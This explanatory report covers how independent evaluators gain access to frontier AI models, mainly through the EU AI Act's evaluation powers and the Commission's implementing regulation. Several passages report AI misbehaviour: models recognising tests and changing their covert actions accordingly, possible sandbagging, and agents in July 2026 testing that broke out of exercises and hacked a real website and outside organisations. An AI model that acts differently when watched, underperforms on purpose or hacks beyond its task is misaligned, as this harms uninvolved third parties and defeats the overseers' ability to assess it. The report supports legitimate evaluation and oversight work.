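# Legal and contractual rights of access for independent AI evaluators

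## What outside evaluators need and where a right of access can come from

An independent external evaluator is a person or body that tests an AI model without answering to its developer or depending on it. Such evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, tendencies such as deception, and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Most of the strongest models run only on servers that their developers control. The public uses them through a chat page or an API, a connection that lets other software send requests. The developer therefore decides who gets more access than an ordinary customer, unless a law or a promise binds it. Developers also test their own models, usually with much deeper access than any outsider, but they work under commercial pressure and can overlook their own mistakes.

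### Who tests from outside

Regulators act under public law. In the European Union, the regulator is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models (those able to perform a wide range of tasks), together with any outside experts the Commission appoints. Government institutes do much of the practical testing. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). That report, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. The international network of such institutes, NAAIMES (2026), has ten members, including Japan, Kenya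 and the EU.

Private organisations specialise in different kinds of testing. METR, a nonprofit, measures, among other things, how long a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Irregular tests hacking ability, and SecureBio tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Developers usually choose these partners themselves and use them for different types of work. OpenAI, for example, distinguishes independent evaluations from reviews of its own methods and from probing by subject experts.

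Academics and journalists mostly use ordinary accounts. They need no invitation, but they must accept the same terms of service as every other customer and can see only what a customer sees.

### What a test requires

The simplest tests require only black-box access, which means the evaluator can send a model prompts and read its answers. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network might build a mock network, open an ordinary account and ask the model to attack. If the model refuses, or a classifier (a separate filter that screens prompts and answers) blocks the reply, the evaluator records a score of zero. That score reflects the safeguards. It doesn't show what the model could do for someone who found a way around them, or for the developer's own staff, who may run the model without them.

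AISI therefore switched off the cyber classifiers when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated networks in July 2026, as OpenAI (2026) reported. Another remedy is a helpful-only version of the model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals.

Too little computing power can hide an ability just as a refusal can. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of hacking skills in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the largest budget, which an evaluator working within a customer's usage limits might never reach.

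Access to output probabilities helps evaluators assess rare behaviour. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a specific harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who draws 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With access to the token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate that answer's probability directly.

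The chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, can change what a result means. OpenAI's playbook describes a test in which Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples, and none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives evidence that a model's recognition that it is being evaluated affects its behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. A customer cannot run this experiment because it requires control over the reasoning text.

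Reading the chain of thought is also not enough, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. Evaluators can look for this recognition in the activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer. Anthropic did so with its model Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators of deception need activations, raw chains of thought, versions with reduced safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. Apollo tests models for the large developers and has an interest in that conclusion, but the figures for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic.

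Evaluators can also use the model's weights and gradients. Weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer. Gradients show how a small change in the weights or activations would alter the output, which lets an evaluator search for a failure systematically instead of guessing at prompts.

The minimum access an evaluator should get is in dispute. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be black-box access, which yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model and exposes less than deeper access would. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outputs alone are not enough, because evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, their choice of prompts skews the result, and they may mistake what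 caused an output if they don't know the system's design. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not suffice for every purpose. But Hurel and colleagues, citing *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), find no agreed meaning of "minimum access", so a developer's promise of "sufficient" access is rather vague.

### Three levels of access and their costs

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make such promises comparable. They divide what a developer can grant into access to the model, information about it, and time.

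Evaluators may have black-box access to a model, grey-box access, which adds some internal signals, or white-box access, which opens its inner workings. They may also receive information about the training data, how the developer deploys the model, its internal test results and its safeguards, each in minimal, substantial or comprehensive detail. For internal test results, the minimum may be only an assurance, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Comprehensive disclosure would mean full reports and transcripts.

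The authors then combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: queries before release, versions saved during training, helpful-only version, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over how the model draws tokens, classifier responses | White-box: all activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, full access to classifiers |
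| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | Settings and tool configurations, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
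| What it supports | Basic assurance; finds obvious vulnerabilities | More reliable estimates of ability and targeted attacks on safeguards | The most accurate estimates, and checks on the developer's own claims |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, models of low systemic risk | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that hangs on the result |

Even AL1 provides much more access than an ordinary account. Charnock and colleagues interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as requiring at least AL1, though its text refers only to "appropriate" access.

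Developers have often granted less time than that. According to the same paper, Apollo and AISI had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three weeks for METR with GPT-5 in 2025 and eight days for SecureBio with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The scheme is also weakest on testing time, because AL2 is supposed to allow longer testing windows than AL1, but both are set at 20 days.

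More of one form of access can partly make up for less of another. For instance, an evaluator with little time can use log-probabilities to get firmer results from fewer samples. Probably nothing can fully replace depth of access, because a hidden trigger planted in a model may escape every black-box test even if the evaluator has read all the documents.

Deeper access carries greater security risks. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. An outsider with access to activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to commit crimes. Charnock and colleagues propose familiar precautions: confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, logs of every action, tests on site, or an API through which evaluators can study internal signals while the weights stay on the developer's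 servers. With these in place, they consider AL2 "clearly within reach". Their argument relies on other industries' experience with auditors, so it is stronger evidence that the precautions are available than that they would stop a determined attacker in AI evaluation.

Evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its keys to public models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

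The taxonomy leaves out a risk that appeared in July 2026, when models under test acted outside the test. AISI had given its agents live internet access and later counted 19 events in which they overstepped the exercise, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. At Irregular, a configuration error put a model online, where it broke into a real website that it apparently mistook for part of the simulation. This harmed the website's owner, who was not involved in the testing. OpenAI responded by reviewing how it approves tests with lowered safeguards.

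The labels are not yet used consistently. Hurel and colleagues borrow AL1 to AL3 but place the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues place them in AL1. An agreement that promised "AL1 access" without listing what it includes would leave unclear whether the evaluator gets either one.

AL3 was also largely hypothetical when Charnock and colleagues described it in January 2026, because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI has since agreed to let the company Goodfire analyse the internals of its models. This was one of four agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, whose own researchers are the main audience for the results.

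More recently, evaluators have sought access to the company as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and that much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Testing the finished model reveals little about either. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore asks for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, including frank conversations with staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October.

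Anyone with enough computing power can run a model with downloadable weights, fine-tune it and inspect its activations, subject to its licence. Much of the evidence for white-box methods comes from research on these models. Evaluators still need the developer's cooperation to see the training data and internal test results, or to test the model before release. Testing before release matters more for these models because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

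### Four sources of access and five questions

For a closed model, access can rest on statute, on a signed commitment, on a contract or on mere tolerance.

A statute binds developers whether they agree or not. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the Commission can order a developer to open a model for evaluation. Signed commitments such as the EU Code are voluntary, but developers that sign the Code accept duties towards external evaluators and are accountable to the AI Office for fulfilling them. An evaluator refused access by a signatory can at most complain, because it is not a party to the commitment.

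A contract gives a named evaluator whatever access the two sides have negotiated. Agreements between developers and government institutes are closest to this type. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* calls the company's agreements "voluntary", and whether a court would enforce such an agreement depends on its wording. A contract can also be a way to meet an obligation that comes from another source, as when a signatory hires an evaluator to meet its duties under the Code.

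When a researcher's tests break the terms of service and the developer doesn't enforce them, the researcher's access depends only on the developer's tolerance. The developer can close the account at any time.

How useful each source of access rights is depends partly on who may demand access, what they may demand, and for how long. The right may belong to any researcher, a short list of approved bodies, or only the state. The levels above describe what evaluators may demand. Duration matters because evaluators can run different tests in four weeks than in eight days.

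An evaluator may be allowed to see evidence that it cannot publish, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR had a high level of access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check it.

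If the developer refuses access, a regulator may be able to impose a fine, and a party to a contract may be able to sue. Either remedy is less useful to an evaluator who needs the same developer's goodwill for the next test. The AI Evaluator Forum letter therefore calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

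## The European Commission's power to order access to a model

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lets the European Commission order a developer to let it test a model. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the power covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

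The Act covers the power in a few short articles. The Commission set out the details in an implementing regulation, a type of secondary law that can specify how an act works but cannot add powers to it. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026).

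In response to the draft, CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, called for narrower powers and more safeguards for developers in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, Uuk (2026) supported the powers in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* and mostly wanted them to go further.

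### From a request for documents to an evaluation

The Commission usually starts with documents. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, it may request the documentation that the Act already requires a developer to draw up, or any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports as examples. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

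In May, Christoph described two ways the AI Office could use this power. It could send requests to every signatory of the EU Code of Practice as routine supervision, or send them only after something went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests of the second kind in October 2026, after their agents had hacked outside organisations. By 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" in these cases and was still assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

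The AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer before it asks for information. It may do so again before it asks for access to the model, to learn about the developer's internal tests, safeguards and procedures. The AI Office can use the dialogue to find out which versions of the model exist and what tools the developer's own testers use, and the developer can use it to argue that narrower access would be enough. The dialogue is optional, so a developer can't insist on one to gain time.

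Next, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It needs the Board's opinion but not its consent.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The first is to check whether the developer complies with the Act. This ground applies to any general-purpose AI model, but only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. This ground applies only to models that carry systemic risk, and the AI Office doesn't have to request documents first. It may act on a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts, known as a qualified alert, but it can also act without one.

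Suppose the developer of a modest translation model sends in documentation too vague to show whether it meets the Act's requirements. The AI Office could evaluate the model on the compliance ground, but only because it had asked for the information and had not received enough. If security researchers showed that one of the most capable models could attack power grids, the AI Office could use the systemic risk ground without first requesting information.

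CCIA Europe wanted the implementing regulation to make clear that access to a model is "only a measure of last resort", but the Commission didn't add this. The request has some support in the Act where access is meant to assess compliance, because the Act has the Commission look to documents first. It would have added a condition that Article 92 doesn't contain for access to investigate systemic risks.

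### What the Commission can order a developer to open

An access decision must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline for providing access and mention the fines for failing to do so. Under Article 2 of Regulation 2026/1755, it must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of the access. It may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much work the connection can handle in a given time).

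Without these minimum requirements, a developer could formally comply with the decision but provide a connection too slow for serious testing. AISI's 100-million-token test of hacking skills, for example, might not finish in time.

The Act describes the access itself in few words. The Commission may request it through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Regulation 2026/1755 gives a much longer list:

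- access through an API
- internal access
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure on which the model runs
- the ability to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model

The regulation doesn't define "system state". A natural reading would include the activations and the text the model is working from, which would allow experiments like the one in which Apollo Research edited a model's reasoning.

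Access may also include "all levels of access granted to employees". The draft ended the list with this phrase. The final text adds "but is not limited to" before it, so employee-level access isn't the maximum. If nobody at a company normally has a tool for studying the model's internals, the Commission can still argue that it needs equivalent access.

This power is enough for the white-box access in AL3, the highest level in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues. The Commission would obtain most of the information in AL3 by requesting it under Article 91, so a complete evaluation may need both powers.

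CCIA Europe called the access in the draft unlimited and "thereby clearly disproportionate". It argued that the Commission should prefer API access, because deeper access could expose trade secrets, and that employee-level access went far beyond comparable EU laws. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that a standard based on employees' access would vary between developers, because companies give their employees different levels of access. The association instead proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives".

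Uuk welcomed the list because testers with only API access can't detect some systemic risks. One of Uuk's examples was METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR described as "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. Uuk also thought a detailed list would reduce the risk of long court battles over what the Act allows.

The Commission kept the list of forms of access, but the final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is close to what AI & Partners asked for. CCIA Europe wanted API access ranked above the other forms, but the final text doesn't do this.

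CCIA Europe's legal argument is weak on source code. Its quotation of the Act's wording on access left out the words "including source code", which show that the legislators meant more than API access. The argument is stronger on weights, which the Act doesn't mention. The Commission has to treat weights as another "appropriate" technical means, and a court could accept this in general but still find that a particular evaluation didn't require them. For example, a demand for the weights would be hard to justify if the Commission only wanted to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

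#### Safeguards that get in the way

Developers must ensure that the access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Usage limits and automatic account bans are obvious examples. The words "or other" could also cover contract terms, such as a clause in the terms of service that forbids attempts to get around safeguards.

It's less clear whether this rule entitles the Commission to a helpful-only version of the model. Uuk asked for the regulation to state that access covers versions "before the application of safety mitigations" as well as the version with safeguards, but the final Article 2 doesn't mention versions without them.

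The Commission still has arguments for demanding versions without safeguards. A classifier that blocks answers about cyberattacks is a technical constraint that impedes tests of hacking ability. If the developer's own staff use a helpful-only version, employee-level access should include it. The case is harder if the developer has never made such a version, because the regulation obliges developers to give access to a model but does not mention training a new variant for the evaluation. The Commission could then ask for the weights and have its experts train the refusals away themselves, but an express rule would avoid the time and skill this takes.

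#### How long the access lasts

Neither the Act nor the regulation sets a minimum period for an evaluation. The "time limit" in an access decision is the date by which the developer must provide access to the model, not how long access must last. The Commission can presumably set the length of access as one of the conditions. Under the regulation's general rules on deadlines, a developer may ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

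To give evaluators more certainty, Uuk proposed that evaluations last as long as the model's complexity and risk required, and that the Commission be able to extend them whenever its experts needed more time. The final text contains no such rule. The omission matters less than it would in a contract, because the Commission writes the access decision and can give itself enough time. But an outside expert who thinks three weeks is too short has no rule to rely on and must persuade the Commission.

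#### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a developer to disable logging that could track or record what the Commission does with the model, but only as far as necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The draft had "disable and remove" where the final text has only "disable".

Uuk supported the rule because a developer that can watch the tests could adapt the model to them. For instance, if the logs contain 500 questions about nerve agents, the developer could train the model to refuse those questions without making it safer in general. The next evaluation would then make the model look safer than it is.

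Citing a security risk, CCIA Europe proposed that developers keep their logs running and that the Commission protect its tests in other ways, such as confidentiality commitments and controlled testing environments. The Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to protect them against cyberattacks, and logs are part of that protection. Data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies or financial regulators may also require logs.

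Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to different kinds of access. When evaluators send prompts through an API, the logs reveal their test questions, and the risk of theft is fairly small. If evaluators handle the weights, however, logs may be the only way to trace a leak. The words "to the extent necessary" allow the Commission to treat these cases differently but don't require it to. For example, it could have the developer stop recording the content of prompts but keep recording who connected and how much data left the server. The deletion of "and remove" is a small concession to CCIA Europe.

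### How outside experts take part

Independent external evaluators can gain access under Article 92 only if the Commission appoints them as experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. A nonprofit, university, journalist or foreign safety institute that suspects a model is dangerous cannot invoke the article itself. The Commission and its AI Office decide whether to use this power.

The Commission can choose its experts in several ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest from evaluators. It can also use such a call to create a standing list, then pick experts from the list without a new selection procedure. It can buy evaluation services under the EU's ordinary procurement rules, or directly appoint members of the scientific panel, a body of experts set up under the Act.

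CCIA Europe objected to direct appointments from the panel, but the final regulation kept them. CCIA Europe argued that, because the panel warns the AI Office about risks, a member who then evaluates the model might not be impartial. It also argued that the Act doesn't give the panel the task of conducting evaluations. This is hard to reconcile with Article 92, which expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts "from the scientific panel". The concern about impartiality is more serious, because a member who voted for an alert may want the evaluation to confirm it. The panel's rules address a related problem. When the Commission appoints a member to an evaluation, it must check whether this could affect the member's current work for the panel, and if so, it gives that work to someone else.

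#### The independence test

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, governance, management, staff or resources with any developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. The draft, as quoted by PPC Land, covered "the 12 months prior to the evaluation", so the final text changed a fixed period into a minimum.

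The Commission must take an expert's recent contracts into account, but they don't automatically exclude the expert. This gives the Commission some discretion in a small field. METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio have all tested models in cooperation with large developers in 2026. A strict ban on experts with recent contracts could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

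Uuk found the draft's test of independence too weak. The draft focused on contracts and could miss research funding, free computing time and seats on advisory boards. It also required no declaration of interest. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks its experts to declare interests over the past five years.

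Uuk's solution was more lenient at first but stricter in the long run. Until 2 August 2028, people could move directly from a developer to evaluation work, so that the field could grow. After that date, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. For the two years before those 12 months, the Commission would consider only ties to the developer under evaluation. Experts could not have ties to any developer during their appointment or take a job with one for 12 months afterwards.

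The Commission adopted part of this proposal. Each expert must now make a declaration of interest, which under the panel's rules covers relevant circumstances of close family members. Uuk had asked the Commission to publish the declarations of experts from outside the panel, but the regulation doesn't require this. It also omits the automatic exclusion and the restriction on later jobs. An expert must stay independent throughout the appointment but could accept a job with a developer as soon as it ends.

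#### The developer's right to comment

CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave developers no formal way to object to an expert, even though they might know about past lawsuits or ties to competitors that the Commission had missed. The final text lets a developer submit "reasoned observations" if it believes an expert doesn't meet the criteria.

The developer can submit observations about an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end an appointment if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. It may also do so if the expert's circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect business secrets. Uuk wanted the Commission to be required to end the appointment of an expert who was no longer independent, but the final wording makes this optional.

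#### Confidentiality and publication

Experts must keep the information they receive confidential and maintain security measures throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess those measures beforehand. CCIA Europe had criticised the draft for only requiring the Commission to "take into account" whether an expert had such measures. It also warned that an expert who evaluated several competing developers might leak one company's secrets to another. The final regulation doesn't forbid experts from evaluating competing developers, but the Commission must consider an expert's earlier appointments when it judges their independence.

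These conditions are restrictive for an evaluator used to publishing. An expert who finds that a model can help build a biological weapon reports this to the Commission, and the Commission mostly decides what the public learns. Uuk asked for a duty to publish a summary of the findings after every evaluation, with trade secrets removed, arguing that the media, civil society and the European Parliament could not otherwise judge how the Commission uses its powers. The final regulation contains no such duty, nor any rule for telling the public that an evaluation has taken place, though it has detailed rules for protecting business secrets.

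### The scientific panel and its alerts

The scientific panel has more influence than any other outside body on whether an evaluation happens. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its rules. The panel may have up to 60 members, and the Commission has recruited 60, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They serve renewable two-year terms, and at least four-fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Members may not be employed by a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public.

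The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for being classified as carrying systemic risk (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). Members may start work on an alert on their own initiative, but issuing it requires a majority of the whole panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

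The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert. The process may take longer than two weeks, because the period begins only when the alert is complete and the AI Office can ask for more information before it decides. The AI Office must therefore consider the alert, but it does not have to have the model tested.

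The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer. The member in charge of a task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 of 60 members, and must show that the task would be impossible without the documents. The AI Office again has two weeks to decide, and it must give reasons if it refuses, which the rules don't expressly require when it closes an alert. Only the member in charge and the other members assigned to the task may read the documents, and only for a limited time.

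An evaluator outside the panel can try to persuade its members. The panel may hold public-interest hearings on a theme, and any three members can request one. The participants and conclusions become public, so a research group could use a hearing to put its evidence about a model on record. The group would have to gather that evidence with whatever access it already had.

The AI Office has also opened several reporting channels, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Anyone can report suspected infringements by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. People who work with a developer can use a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a general-purpose AI model can complain about the model's developer through a separate channel. If such a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission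 must hear the complainant before closing them.

None of these channels gives an independent researcher a right to see the model or take part in the case. Uuk proposed a formal way for researchers and civil society groups to submit evidence during proceedings, as third parties can in EU competition cases, but the final regulation doesn't include one. Uuk also wanted the regulation to protect complainants' identities, because a company that depends on a model may fear losing access to it. The AI Office promises to treat reports confidentially, but the regulation has no specific rule on a complainant's identity.

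### What can follow an evaluation

*Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with certain of its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may ask for steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can't request such steps on the basis of documents alone, so the evaluators' findings have legal weight. The Act doesn't attach the same condition to the more drastic step of taking a model off the market, which the Commission must only find "necessary and appropriate".

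The AI Office may hold another structured dialogue before it requests measures. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by changing their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law. An early offer may therefore be cheaper for the developer than a long dispute. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks a binding promise.

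#### Interim measures

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

CCIA Europe wanted to delete this rule. It argued that the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on product safety checks, allow interim measures only against AI systems (finished products), not the models inside them. Many products may depend on one model, and such measures could be unworkable for open-source models. If the Commission kept the rule, CCIA Europe wanted developers to have a right to be heard and the Commission to show a "direct and immediate" risk.

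Uuk argued that interim measures should also be available after proceedings have begun, and that the regulation should state that they apply to models already in use, because a faulty model can quickly affect many companies and users.

The Commission kept the draft's wording, although both sides had asked for amendments. CCIA Europe may still have the better legal argument. The Act authorises the Commission to lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and a power to stop the sale of a model isn't obviously either. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model where necessary, so the regulation only sets out how it may do so in an emergency. Only the EU's courts can decide this, and they would probably do so only after the Commission had used the power.

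Interim measures could also put pressure on a developer that refuses access. The Act obliges developers to provide the access the Commission requests, so refusing is itself an infringement. The Commission could try to keep the model off the market while the dispute continued, but only if it also had evidence of serious and urgent danger.

### Fines for refusing access

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently

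- breaks the Act's rules,
- fails to comply with a request for information or gives a misleading answer,
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, or
- fails to give access for an evaluation.

The same maximum applies to all four: 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If *T* is the turnover, then:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million

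The Commission can fine a developer that refuses to open a model up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. For one with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that point, smaller developers risk a larger share of their turnover.

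These are maximum amounts. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account commitments the developer has made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. By comparison, Christoph notes that fines can reach 6% of turnover under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and 4% under the EU's data protection law.

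The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules, which removes one incentive to hide evidence. If the maximum for refusal were much lower, a developer with a dangerous model might prefer to pay that fine rather than let an evaluation reveal an infringement. A developer could still gamble that the Commission would treat a refusal as less serious when it set the actual amount.

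#### From preliminary findings to a decision

The Commission can use its powers to request documents and access before it opens formal proceedings. After opening them, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The developer can then see the documents mentioned in those findings, with other parties' secrets removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the developer may see almost the whole file without redactions, but not the Commission's internal documents. If the findings rely on an outside expert's evaluation report, that expert should expect the developer's specialists to examine the methods closely.

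CCIA Europe thought that this access to the file put source code and trade secrets at risk, and it asked for more time and flexibility elsewhere in the procedure. Most of its procedural requests had little or no effect:

| Issue | Draft of March 2026 | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
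| Length of the answer | 50 pages, plus annexes | Exceptions for complex technical cases | 50 pages, plus annexes |
| Time to object when the Commission plans to disclose information claimed as confidential | One week | Extensions for large or complex files | One week |
| Reopening a closed case | Possible "at any time" | Only if significant new evidence appears | Possible by decision, with a list of examples; "at any time" is gone |
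| Sharing data in real time through an API | The Commission defines the method | Drop the rule or consult the developer | The Commission may first invite the developer to propose other methods |

The longer reply time is the clearest gain for developers, though it is still a week less than CCIA Europe regarded as the minimum. The Commission can extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons.

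The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement is continuing, from the day it ends. Any step in the Commission's investigation, including a request for access to the model, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years. Court proceedings against a Commission decision pause the period. CCIA Europe had wanted each investigative step to pause the period instead of restarting it. A developer therefore can't realistically escape a fine by delaying, but the Commission isn't under much pressure to act quickly.

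Limited resources may slow the Commission further. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030. In a precedent under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first cases within months after the largest platforms' duties began in August 2023, but none of those cases led to a fine in the first year.

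A developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. An appeal may take years, and by then the model may be obsolete.

Fining a developer also doesn't give the Commission access to its model. For such cases, EU law has periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company disobeys. The AI Act and Regulation 2026/1755 both mention these payments, but neither sets out when the Commission may impose them, by what procedure or up to what amount. Uuk pointed out this gap in the draft and asked the Commission to fill it, but it didn't. A rich developer could therefore choose to pay a single fine and keep its model closed, unless the Commission also restricted the model's sale.

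## Whether the EU powers reach unreleased models

Outside tests are most useful before a release, while the developer can still fix a model or decide not to launch it. But the AI Act exempts much of developers' pre-release work, and lawyers disagree about how far the exemption goes. Stan reported in August that the Commission can evaluate models "before release". The Act supports this for some unreleased models, but probably not for a completely new one that nobody uses yet.

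### What the Act exempts

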